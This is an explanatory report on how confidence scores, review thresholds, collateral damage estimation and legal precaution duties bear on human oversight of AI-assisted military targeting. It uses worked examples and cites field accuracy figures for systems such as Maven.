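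The expected calibration error is an average, so it can hide a large gap between confidence and accuracy in one bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues define a second measure, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In a tiered oversight scheme, the gap above the review threshold matters most, because nobody inspects those detections before the officer does.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident, unlike those of a decade earlier. They suggested that this was because training can keep improving a network's measure of fit by pushing its scores closer to 1, even after the network labels nearly all its training images correctly. However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that some current image models are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their scores suggest. Underconfidence wastes analysts'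 time on correct detections, while overconfidence lets wrong ones through.

### Ways to correct a score or withhold an answer

Temperature scaling corrects scores after training. Engineers divide every logit by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images held back from training. With a temperature of 2, the vehicle's scores change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Scaling never changes which label comes first, in this case "tank", so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but they assumed that the training, held-back and later images all came from the same distribution.

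In selective classification, the machine answers only when its score is above a threshold, such as the 95% threshold in the War College's moderate workflow, and leaves the other cases to a person. The scores don't need to be calibrated, but wrong answers do need to have lower scores than right ones. With enough labelled images from the same source, engineers can choose a threshold that very probably keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit.

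Learning to defer also takes the person's ability into account. Engineers train the system on images and human decisions about them, so that it learns which cases people handle better than it does. A detection with a 90% chance of being right may go to an analyst who is right about similar images 99% of the time. One with a 70% chance may stay with the machine if analysts are right about such images no more than 60% of the time. The training aims to keep the average harm from errors by the person and the machine together low, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular vehicle will be identified correctly.

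Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one. A common version works as follows:

1. Engineers take n labelled images that played no part in training. For each one, they subtract the score of the true label from 1.
2. They sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will tolerate. With 999 images and an α of 0.05, this is the 950th.
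3. For a new image, the set includes every label for which 1 minus the score is no larger than that value.

If the 950th value is 0.90, the set includes every label that scores at least 0.10. The vehicle's set then contains "tank" and "truck" but not "tractor". A scheme could send every detection with more than one label to an analyst. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true label at least 95% of the time, however poor the classifier, provided the new images and the labelled ones are like random draws from the same source.

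The 95% guarantee is an average over all vehicles. If 1% of them are missile launchers, the sets could omit the right label for every launcher and still meet it. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 95% of the single-label sets are right, and those are the sets that would skip review. Engineers can calibrate each type of target separately, but they then need enough labelled examples of each type, and rare targets have few.

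| Method | What happens to a doubtful detection | What holds if new images resemble the labelled ones | What holds if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | It keeps its label and gets a corrected score | Scores usually match accuracy better | No guarantee |
| Selective classification | It goes to a person | The error rate among accepted answers very probably stays below the limit | No guarantee |
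| Learning to defer | It goes to a person who is likely to do better | The average cost of errors should be low | No guarantee, and a change of reviewers can also upset it |
| Conformal prediction | It gets several possible labels | The set contains the true label at the chosen rate, on average | No guarantee, unless engineers know how the images changed and correct for it |

The condition for these guarantees is hard to meet in war because the enemy has a reason to break it. In *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) warns that adversaries modify their equipment and use deception, so models trained on a fixed collection of images may quickly go out of date.

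### When conditions differ from the training data

Lehmann and colleagues tested how confidence scores change when satellite images get worse. They trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five strengths. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud.

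The confidence scores did not fall nearly as much as accuracy. For the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.400 under medium cloud. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images as it would be in practice, left it at 0.403. Averaging several classifiers helped only partly. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

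Selective classification, which sets aside the predictions with the lowest scores, also stopped helping as the corruption got worse. On clean images, setting aside the lowest 10% made the rest more accurate, but this gain shrank to zero because many wrong predictions had high scores. A buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on clean images, because the encoders' calibration ranking on those images had almost no relation to their ranking under medium cloud.

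Other recent results are more encouraging. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a different region. Some models were adapted from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad data. These were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and combining several models improved calibration further. But methods that improved calibration in new conditions often worsened it in familiar ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that the calibration of current image models remained stable even under severe changes.

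These studies tested different things. Lehmann and colleagues labelled whole satellite scenes rather than single vehicles, left their encoders unchanged during training and used simulated damage. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that findings from simulated damage may not carry over to real changes. A force therefore can't infer a classifier's calibration in a new theatre from the type of model or from a test in clear weather. It has to label recent images from that theatre and measure the classifier's calibration on them.

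Until it has done so, it could use a warning that does not depend on the score. Lehmann and colleagues point to detectors that measure how far a network's internal response to an image is from its responses to the training images. Whenever such a detector raises an alarm, a scheme could send every detection to an analyst, however high the scores are. It is not yet known whether these signals can also produce better-calibrated scores.

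A language model can also state its confidence as part of its answer, but that number is generated text and need not match how often the model is right. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. Their calibration also improved on two sets of questions from other fields, though the paper concludes that calibration outside the training distribution remains difficult. According to Air Force Times, Maven, the main US targeting software, uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance. Unlike the questions in *CALIBER*, such a ranking has no known correct answer, so nobody can measure its calibration without first agreeing on what counts as correct.

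### Deriving a review threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated score does not settle how high it must be to skip review. That depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the output is right
- C is the harm of acting on a wrong output
- q is the chance that a reviewer catches an error
- r is the cost of the review, in the same units as C

Without review, the expected harm is (1 − p)C. With review, some errors still get past the reviewer, and the review has its own cost, so the total is (1 − q)(1 − p)C + r. Review pays when it saves more than it costs:

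q(1 − p)C > r

Solving for p gives the threshold below which a person should look:

p = 1 − r/(qC)

If a wrong output does 1,000 times as much harm as doing a review, and a reviewer catches half the errors, the threshold is 1 − 1/500 = 0.998. A person should review any output with a lower chance of being right.

A threshold this high is difficult to use. At 0.998, no more than one output in 500 can be wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, analysts would have to check about 1,500 randomly chosen outputs from that part of the scale and find no errors. The satellite models tested by Lehmann and colleagues had an average calibration gap of 0.034 on clean images, 17 times the 0.002 between this threshold and certainty. The gap may be smaller among the highest scores, but to find out, analysts would have to check those detections, which would normally skip review.

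### Why worse reviewers justify less review

If reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, the threshold in the same example falls from 0.998 to 0.99. Under the formula, worse reviewers therefore justify less review, because a check that catches fewer errors is less useful.

The formula treats the reviewer's ability as fixed, but a force can improve it. If an output has a 99% chance of being right and C is again 1,000r, the expected harm without review is 10r. A reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors reduces the harm to 9r, but the review adds r, so the total is still 10r. A reviewer who catches half reduces the harm to 5r, for a total of 6r. Raising the catch rate from a tenth to half through better training, clearer images or more time per image would save 4r on each such detection, minus the resources needed for the improvement. A commander who learns that reviewers catch few errors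 should consider improving the review before cancelling it.

The formula also leaves out the correct outputs that a reviewer rejects. If f is the chance of rejecting a correct output and L is the resulting loss, review is worthwhile only when q(1 − p)C is greater than r + fpL. This matters most when p is high, because nearly every output is correct and the reviewer has many chances to reject a real target.

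### Putting a number on a wrong strike

A force can measure q and f by giving reviewers images with known answers, but no test can measure C, which may include the deaths of civilians or friendly soldiers. There is no accepted way to weigh lives against minutes of an analyst's time, and the people who would be harmed have no say in setting one. The law of war also limits how a force may weigh such harm.

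It can be hard to judge how serious a mistake is, even when it kills nobody by accident. Lowrance and colleagues describe labelling a T-72 tank as a T-90 as a relatively minor error. Pierson argues the opposite about the same two Russian-made tanks, because the distinction between them can have operational, legal and escalation implications.

The case for writing down how much worse a wrong output is than a review anyway is that every threshold implies a number. Suppose that scores are calibrated and reviewers catch half of the errors. A threshold of 95%, the example figure for the War College's moderate workflow, makes sense only if a wrong output is about 40 times as bad as a review. A cut-off of 66, as with the controller's dial in the middle, implies a ratio of about six. If the only burden of a review is five minutes of the analyst's time, a ratio of six would make a wrong output equivalent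 to half an hour of work. Even a ratio of 1,000 would make it equivalent to only about 83 hours.

Supporters of light review answer that the authorising officer may catch the error later, so only some wrong outputs lead to a wrong strike. How much this lowers C depends on how many errors the officer catches. They also argue that a review delays the strike as well as taking the analyst's time. If enemy artillery is firing on friendly troops, more troops may die during a five-minute delay, and r can then be large enough to justify skipping the review. This is the best argument for letting the threshold vary with the situation, but it does not apply to a parked vehicle that threatens nobody and will still be there in an hour.

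### Rare targets and false alarms

A classifier can do well in tests and still produce mostly false alerts if the targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The classifier detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 vehicles. It produces 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8.7% of its alerts are right.

If engineers had tested the same software on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, about 99% of its alerts would have been right. A score calibrated on that test set would be far too high in the field, even if every field image looked just like a test image. Engineers can correct the score if they know how common launchers are in the field, but this is often what the force is trying to find out.

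Even after review, false alerts can outnumber true ones. If a reviewer catches half of the false alerts and accepts every true one, about 500 false alerts remain alongside the 95 true ones. For half of the alerts to be correct before review, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

Another remedy is a second sensor. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree leaves about 90 launchers and 10 false alerts, but raises the number of missed launchers from five to about ten. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, told The Cipher Brief that he wanted several overlapping sources for a positive identification. But a good decoy may fool both sensors, in which case the second adds little.

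Small error rates matter at the scale of NGA's work. Whitworth estimated that an object his agency needs to identify fills about 0.02% of the field of view, so one image has room for about 5,000 objects of that size. In MeriTalk (2025), he spoke of AI sifting through "millions of detectors" a day, apparently meaning detections. If 1% of a million detections a day were false, analysts would have 10,000 false ones to find.

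### Accuracy in the field

The best-known example of a misleading score comes from a US Air Force test of an experimental target recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in 2021, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first worked with slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. The testers then switched to a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence score indicated 90% accuracy.

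The 90% was the program's own confidence, not an accuracy rate the Air Force had measured. Simpson gave a rough figure for one test and blamed the training data, but a gap of 65 percentage points would make most review thresholds ineffective. If each detection had scored about 0.9, a scheme that sent only scores below 0.8 to analysts would have let every detection through without review, and three in four would have been wrong.

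Maven had similar trouble with unfamiliar conditions. The programme began in 2017 with software to detect objects in drone video. More than half of the software's early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme. When the United States began using Maven over Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book. The advocacy group ARI says the vision models were trained on images of the Middle East and were of little use in Ukraine until the programme added images from there.

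The most specific public figures, from a 2024 Bloomberg report, are that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, notes that the training data emphasised deserts and that accuracy dropped elsewhere. Air Force Times, citing the same Pentagon data, reports that accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures do not separate false alarms from missed objects or show what confidence scores the wrong detections had, so they cannot be used to set a review threshold.

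They are also old for such a fast-moving technology, and Maven's models have probably improved since. But officials have published more about speed than about accuracy. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the delay before a detection had fallen by 80% in a year, and he called the speed of running the models the best measure of progress. Defense One (2025) reported the same reduction and his statement that work on the models was improving their accuracy, but it gave no accuracy figure. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (May 2026) described a 90-day process in which the agency validates companies' computer vision models. No newer official accuracy rate for Maven seems to be public.

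Pierson considers the technology mature and wants software to make the first pass over all imagery, with people searching by hand only in exceptional cases. She gives no accuracy figures to show that the technology is mature. She also writes that there is "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores", so analysts would have little official guidance on how far to trust the software's scores.

### Targets that never receive a score

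A launcher that the software doesn't detect has no score, so no threshold can send it to a reviewer. Engineers can make the software display weaker detections, which will reveal some of the missed targets but add many false alerts. The software may not detect a well-camouflaged launcher at any setting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because of camouflage.

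Lowrance and colleagues recommend spot checks for finding missed targets, but when targets are rare, a small random check will usually find nothing. In the example with 100 launchers, the software misses five, which are among the 98,906 vehicles it did not flag. If analysts check 1,000 of those vehicles at random, there is a 95% chance they will find no launchers, and they might wrongly conclude that the software misses none.

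Searching images of places where launchers are likely to be is more efficient. Analysts can search a set of these images completely, without seeing the software's results, and then compare the two lists. If they find 40 launchers and the software flagged 30 of them, its estimated detection rate is 75%. Searching independently is worthwhile because people and software miss different things. During one American raid, Kraus writes, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

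The 75% estimate will be too high if both the analysts and the software miss the best-hidden launchers. To test for this, a force can camouflage some of its own vehicles at recorded positions, photograph them with the same sensors and count how many the software finds.

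## How civilian harm and legal duties raise the required check

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score does not measure the risk to people near the target. If the armoured vehicle is beside a clinic, a strike can kill patients even if the identification is correct. Armed forces therefore use other thresholds, based on the harm a strike may cause. In the US system, these thresholds can move a decision from a local commander to the Secretary of Defense even when the classifier's score stays the same.

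### Positive identification

Under the US method for estimating civilian harm, the force must first positively identify the target, and the process stops if it has not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that an object of attack is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

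The definition contains no percentage, and a classifier's score can't be used as one because it rates only the type of object, while the standard is about legal status. A classifier may well give a tank on a plinth outside a barracks a score of 0.99 as a tank, but that tank could be protected, because the US categories of protected sites include monuments on military bases.

A later edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), defines identification more broadly. Identification can come from visual recognition, electronic systems or other technical means, and the wording does not require a person to look at an image. Staff must establish identification while developing the target and again before the attack.

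The Joint Chiefs note in both editions that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The rest of the method does little to catch this error, because it mainly involves counting people around a target that is presumed to be correctly identified. If a supposed military vehicle is really a tractor alone in a field, the estimate of civilian casualties can be zero even though the strike would kill the driver.

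### No-strike lists

A no-strike list records places and other entities that the law of war or a force's own rules protect from attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected facilities into categories by sensitivity. Category I includes medical facilities, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams whose failure would flood civilian areas. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, public utilities and food stores. Each regional commander approves a list, and staff must check every dynamic target against it.

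Software can do this check almost instantly by comparing coordinates, but a clinic that opened last month may not be on the list. Analysts therefore also search images of the area, which should be no more than 90 days old. A commander may extend this limit to 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. Staff can also add an unverified site to the list to protect it while they investigate.

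A listed place can lose its protection. If enemy forces store weapons in a school, the command may remove it from the list and attack it. Before attacking a hospital that has lost its protection, the command must give a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply. A target next to a listed building can still be lawful to attack, but staff must then estimate the harm to the building and the people inside.

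### The five levels of collateral damage estimation

Collateral damage estimation predicts the harm that a strike may do to people and objects that are not lawful targets. US analysts start with a rough, cautious calculation and refine it only if they need to. For each weapon or class of weapons, they use a collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of the explosion with likely errors in aim and in the target's location. They draw this radius around the target. If no protected object lies inside it, the result is "low" and they stop. Otherwise the result is "high" and they move to the next level:

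1. Level 1 uses one very large radius that covers almost every conventional weapon in the US inventory. A "low" result puts no restrictions on the choice of weapon.
2. Level 2 uses radii for precision-guided weapons.
3. Level 3 considers particular weapons and fuses, including unguided bombs and artillery.
4. Level 4 adds restrictions. A bomb may need a delayed fuse, for example, so that it explodes underground or inside the target building and the earth or walls absorb the fragments.
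5. Level 5 estimates the number of civilian casualties, both dead and injured.

At levels 1 to 3, the radius marks the distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4 the limit is less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings, on the assumption that civilians are indoors. For each building still within reach at level 5, analysts calculate:

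casualties = floor area × share of building affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is and whether the people are indoors. The population densities come from regional tables with separate figures for day and night, and staff can replace them with better local information.

The Joint Chiefs warn against treating the result as a precise casualty count. The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and people whose presence analysts cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and that the officer who approved the strike did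 not know the civilians were there.

Some attacks, including those with tank guns and aircraft cannon, need no formal estimate. When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that increases risk.

### Casualty cut-offs and who must approve

Under the 2015 method, a strike needed higher approval if its level 5 estimate exceeded the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number in each operation's rules of engagement. The decision then went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it. Some strikes with low estimates also needed higher approval, for example if they might release a toxic plume or have effects across a border.

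The cut-off was not a legal limit on deaths, so a strike above it could be lawful. A strike below it could still be unlawful if the target had little military value.

According to Defense Daily, these limits grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. The US limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Israeli officers have described similar limits in Gaza.

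The Pentagon dropped the cut-offs in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that they were neither effective nor useful. The experience of Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State group, gives this some support. Whenever he asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, for a higher number, Austin told him to use his own judgment, so the referral added delay but little scrutiny.

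Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that cut-offs make commanders think about civilians, and that lower cut-offs lead to less harm. His argument is compatible with Gersten's account, because a low cut-off may discourage officers from proposing a strike. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a cut-off of zero prolongs a war and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities.

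A cut-off is useful only if the estimates are reliable. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it is generally not practical to develop statistics on how well a single estimation tool reduces civilian casualties. Larry Lewis of CNA strongly disagreed and said the Pentagon needs such statistics because predicted and actual harm differ. Without comparing the two, a commander can't know how often a strike expected to cause two casualties causes 20.

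The current rules for referring strikes upwards are not public. The 2009 edition of the US method has been public since 2011, and the 2015 edition is in the Pentagon's freedom-of-information reading room, but Defense Daily describes the edition that removed the cut-offs as classified. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites an edition from July 2024 and still includes all five levels. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain use the same course material.

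France's public doctrine on the subject is also old. The French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) presents estimation as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework. The US Joint Chiefs likewise state that the method should not be the only reason for delaying fire on a lawful target.

### The legal duties behind the thresholds

Commanders have legal duties towards civilians whatever their own force's procedures require. The main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its articles matter most here:

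- Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.
- Article 51 prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the rule of proportionality.
- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

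The duty to cancel an attack continues after the authorising officer has approved it. To meet this duty, a force needs someone who can receive new information and still stop the attack.

By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the treaty, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. The ICRC holds that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the Protocol and apply to both international and internal conflicts. Its study of customary law includes the duty to take precautions as Rule 15, as the aid organisation Diakonia notes.

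The United States accepts proportionality and feasible precautions, but for years it rejected the rule that people should be presumed civilian in case of doubt. The 2016 US manual, quoted in Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*, denied that any such legal presumption exists. American officials were concerned that it would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. They reversed the position in 2023, and the new text, reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, calls the changes significant but finds that they create confusion about how to apply them.

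Neither the Protocol nor the US manual gives a percentage for doubt. A calibrated score of 0.97 still leaves a 3% chance of error, and if any chance of error counted as doubt, hardly any attack could go ahead. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that people are presumed civilian only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. It added that this presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is stricter about verification and says that even slight doubt obliges those planning an attack to seek more information.

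### Whether a commander may choose to verify less

With the War College dial, a commander can remove reviews by accepting more risk. Whether the law permits this depends on what is feasible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A five-minute review may not be feasible while friendly troops are under attack. It is feasible when the target is a parked vehicle that threatens nobody and an analyst is free, even if the commander is willing to accept mistakes.

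Lawyers differ in how much they emphasize a commander's good faith and the duty to verify targets. When the Department of Defense announced its 2023 revision, it stressed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments, even in high-intensity conflicts. Another commentary from the Lieber Institute welcomes the reference to good faith but adds that commanders must also take feasible precautions to verify the target. Queguiner, writing in the ICRC's law journal, likewise treats feasibility as the limit on what an attacker must do. The wording of Article 57 supports this stricter reading, because it requires everything feasible and makes no exception for a commander's willingness to take risks.

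Staffing is a harder case. A force that buys fast detection software but hires no more analysts will often be unable to review every target in time. This shortage limits what is feasible at the moment of attack. But Article 57 also requires constant care for civilians throughout military operations, which is a reason to hold planners responsible for a shortage they could have foreseen.

These duties do not require a person to perform each check. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas, notes that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process a force may use AI. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the inquiry into a US strike on an Iranian school would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. By that test,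 a second sensor might verify a target better than an analyst's hurried glance. But relying on the software would be hard to defend if nobody had tested it in similar conditions.

*The Cove*, the Australian Army's professional forum, published a proposal in 2026 that would make reliance on AI easier to examine. In its scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to decide on an AI recommendation with a score of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. Under the proposal, the legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. A second person would have to approve any AI-recommended strike whose estimated harm exceeded a set threshold.

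### The same detection in the desert and beside a clinic

Suppose the classifier scores the vehicle 0.84 in both places and the War College dial is in the middle. The controller assigns minimum involvement both times because it uses neither the location nor the estimated harm.

The US method of 2015 treats the two cases very differently. In open desert, staff must positively identify the vehicle, confirm that the rules of engagement allow the attack and check the no-strike list. No protected object lies within the level 1 radius, so the result is "low". The commander who already has authority over such targets decides whether to attack, and may use the howitzer battery the software recommended. The distances and population figures in this example are invented because the actual radii are in restricted tables.

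If the vehicle is 30 metres from a clinic, a Category I site, the clinic is inside the radius at levels 1, 2 and 3. At level 4 the analysts try a guided bomb with a delayed fuse, but its 40-metre radius still includes the clinic. Unguided artillery shells are even worse, and the Joint Chiefs highly discourage them at this level if guided weapons are available. The analysts might find a smaller weapon or move the aiming point. If neither would work, they must estimate casualties.

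The clinic has 5,000 square feet of floor space, 60% of it within the radius. By day it holds eight people per 1,000 square feet, so 24 people are in the affected part. Because the building is only in the outer half of the radius, the casualty factor is 0.25 and the estimate is six casualties. At night the clinic holds one person per 1,000 square feet, and the estimate falls to 0.75 casualties.

| | Open desert | Beside the clinic, by day |
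|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| War College workflow | Minimum involvement | Minimum involvement |
| Positive identification | Required | Required |
| Protected sites within reach | None | One, in Category I |
| Final estimate | Level 1, low | Level 5, with six casualties |
| Weapon | Any suitable one | Guided bomb with a delayed fuse |
| Who decides if the cut-off is five | The commander with authority over such targets | The Secretary of Defense or President, unless they have delegated the decision |

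The local commander could keep the decision by waiting until night if the cut-off were five, but with a cut-off of zero, the night strike would also need higher approval. Since 2018, the last row has depended on rules that are not public.

The standard for positive identification is the same in both places, but a mistake beside the clinic could also kill patients. In a targeting doctrine it has since replaced, NATO (2016) called for particular care with targets near no-strike sites. The United States entered a reservation to the passage because it bases the duty to minimise civilian harm on proportionality rather than on the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. The formula for the review threshold also supports taking more care. If a wrong strike is 10,000 rather than 1,000 times as bad as a review, and reviewers still catch half the errors, the score needed to skip review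 rises from 0.998 to 0.9998.

Both vehicles score 0.84, far below either threshold. If the score is calibrated, there is a 16% chance that the vehicle in the desert is something else, and the "low" result there does not reduce that chance.

### What software can compute

Most of the work in this example is arithmetic. Software can search the no-strike list, look up radii, measure distances and multiply floor space by population density. The Pentagon already uses such tools, although the Joint Targeting School covers automation only in an optional one-hour lesson after the final exams.

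AI could also improve the information used in the estimate. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 Iraq war, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures. He later worked with a university on using mobile phone data to show when people were in an area. Software that analyses live video could alert the authorising officer to pedestrians whom the standard method leaves out.

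Until someone compares the estimates of civilian harm with actual casualties, a low estimate is a poor reason to remove a human check, though a high one is a good reason to add one. The method makes some cautious assumptions, such as rounding up its radii, but it also omits passers-by and secondary explosions. Under the moderate workflow in the War College scheme, a target can skip review if the estimated harm is low.

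Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. The advantage depends on the commander's plan, on other ways of achieving the same result and on what the enemy will do if the target survives. A person also has to answer for the decision. According to Lyngaas, experts say that people should never hand over the judgement of how much civilian harm is acceptable. But keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee a real judgement. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias in legal assessments can lead a person to passively approve the software's recommendations.

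A serious counterargument is that commanders have already turned part of this judgement into a number, and software could apply a casualty cut-off consistently to thousands of targets without being affected by fatigue or a desire for revenge. On this view, people would still make the moral choice when they set the number. Gersten's account shows why this appeals to commanders, who wanted a figure in advance so that they would not have to argue with lawyers while a target drove away.

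But one number cannot suit both a gun that is shelling a town and an identical gun that has run out of ammunition. US forces therefore set different cut-offs for different targets. Gersten gave examples of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Software would need a similar value for every target and would have to revise it as the battle changed. Even then, the software would be using these values for more than US forces did. The cut-offs only determined who had to approve a strike, and that person still had to decide whether the expected harm was excessive.

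## What human reviewers catch and miss

The formula for the review threshold treated the reviewer's catch rate as a given. Experiments suggest this rate varies a great deal with the reviewer's skill, the evidence on the screen and how capable the machine seems.

### What the reviewer has to work with

The analyst who reviews the vehicle at the edge of the wood sees an image with a box, a label and a score of 0.84. The screen may also list other sources behind the label, such as an intercepted radio signal. The analyst may notice from the image that the vehicle labelled a tank has a tractor's wheels, but can't tell from it whether the vehicle has since driven off and a civilian lorry has taken its place.

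Some software lets the reviewer do more than accept or refuse a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool whose users can confirm or reject additional data before it is used to check for possible harm to civilians. This helps if users can tell whether the data is right.

In The Cove's scenario, an officer has 90 seconds to make a targeting decision. Intelligence staff from a partner country, none of whom the officer has met, spent 16 hours building the "pattern of life", a record of activity around the target. The partner also supplied the AI model. The officer can't repeat 16 hours of work in 90 seconds, so the decision rests largely on trust in the partner's staff and model.

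Rejecting a recommendation usually takes the reviewer more effort and carries more personal risk than approving it. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, gives the example of a screen on which questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. Talbert adds that career risk and a commander's attitude to delay affect reviewers as much as the software's design does. An analyst who wrongly rejects a launcher may have to explain the decision that afternoon, while a wrong approval may not be discovered for months.

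### Approving an output and verifying it

Reviewers verify a recommendation by comparing it with evidence that doesn't come from the same output, such as a second sensor or a report from troops who can see the target. Because they can also approve a recommendation without doing this, a log of approvals does not show how many targets anyone verified. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the speed of the American process is eroding the ability to cross-check.

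Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning, for example by overlooking a clinic that it did not mark. Some reviewers never open the evidence that contradicts the software, while others see it and defer to the software anyway. Making the evidence easier to open may help reviewers who never look at it, but will do little for those who defer after seeing it.

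The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. Both have contributed to deaths. Talbert writes that Patriot missile crews in the Iraq war in 2003 trusted automated threat classifications over contradicting human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as algorithm aversion, in which the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced its output with their own wrong judgement.

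Talbert's main concern is a different failure, which he calls the triage trap. Software that shows only its "best" target has already discarded the alternatives, so even an alert reviewer has nothing to compare the target with. He describes a training exercise in which he helped play the enemy. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras missed a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered, and it ranked that camera's pictures below others. After another sensor indicated that the man might have left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could do this only because the raw footage was still available.

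### How many errors remain

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 2, and one who catches 30% leaves 7:

errors left = recommendations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If both reviewers accept all 90 correct recommendations, the authorising officer receives either 92 targets of which 2 are wrong, or 97 of which 7 are wrong.

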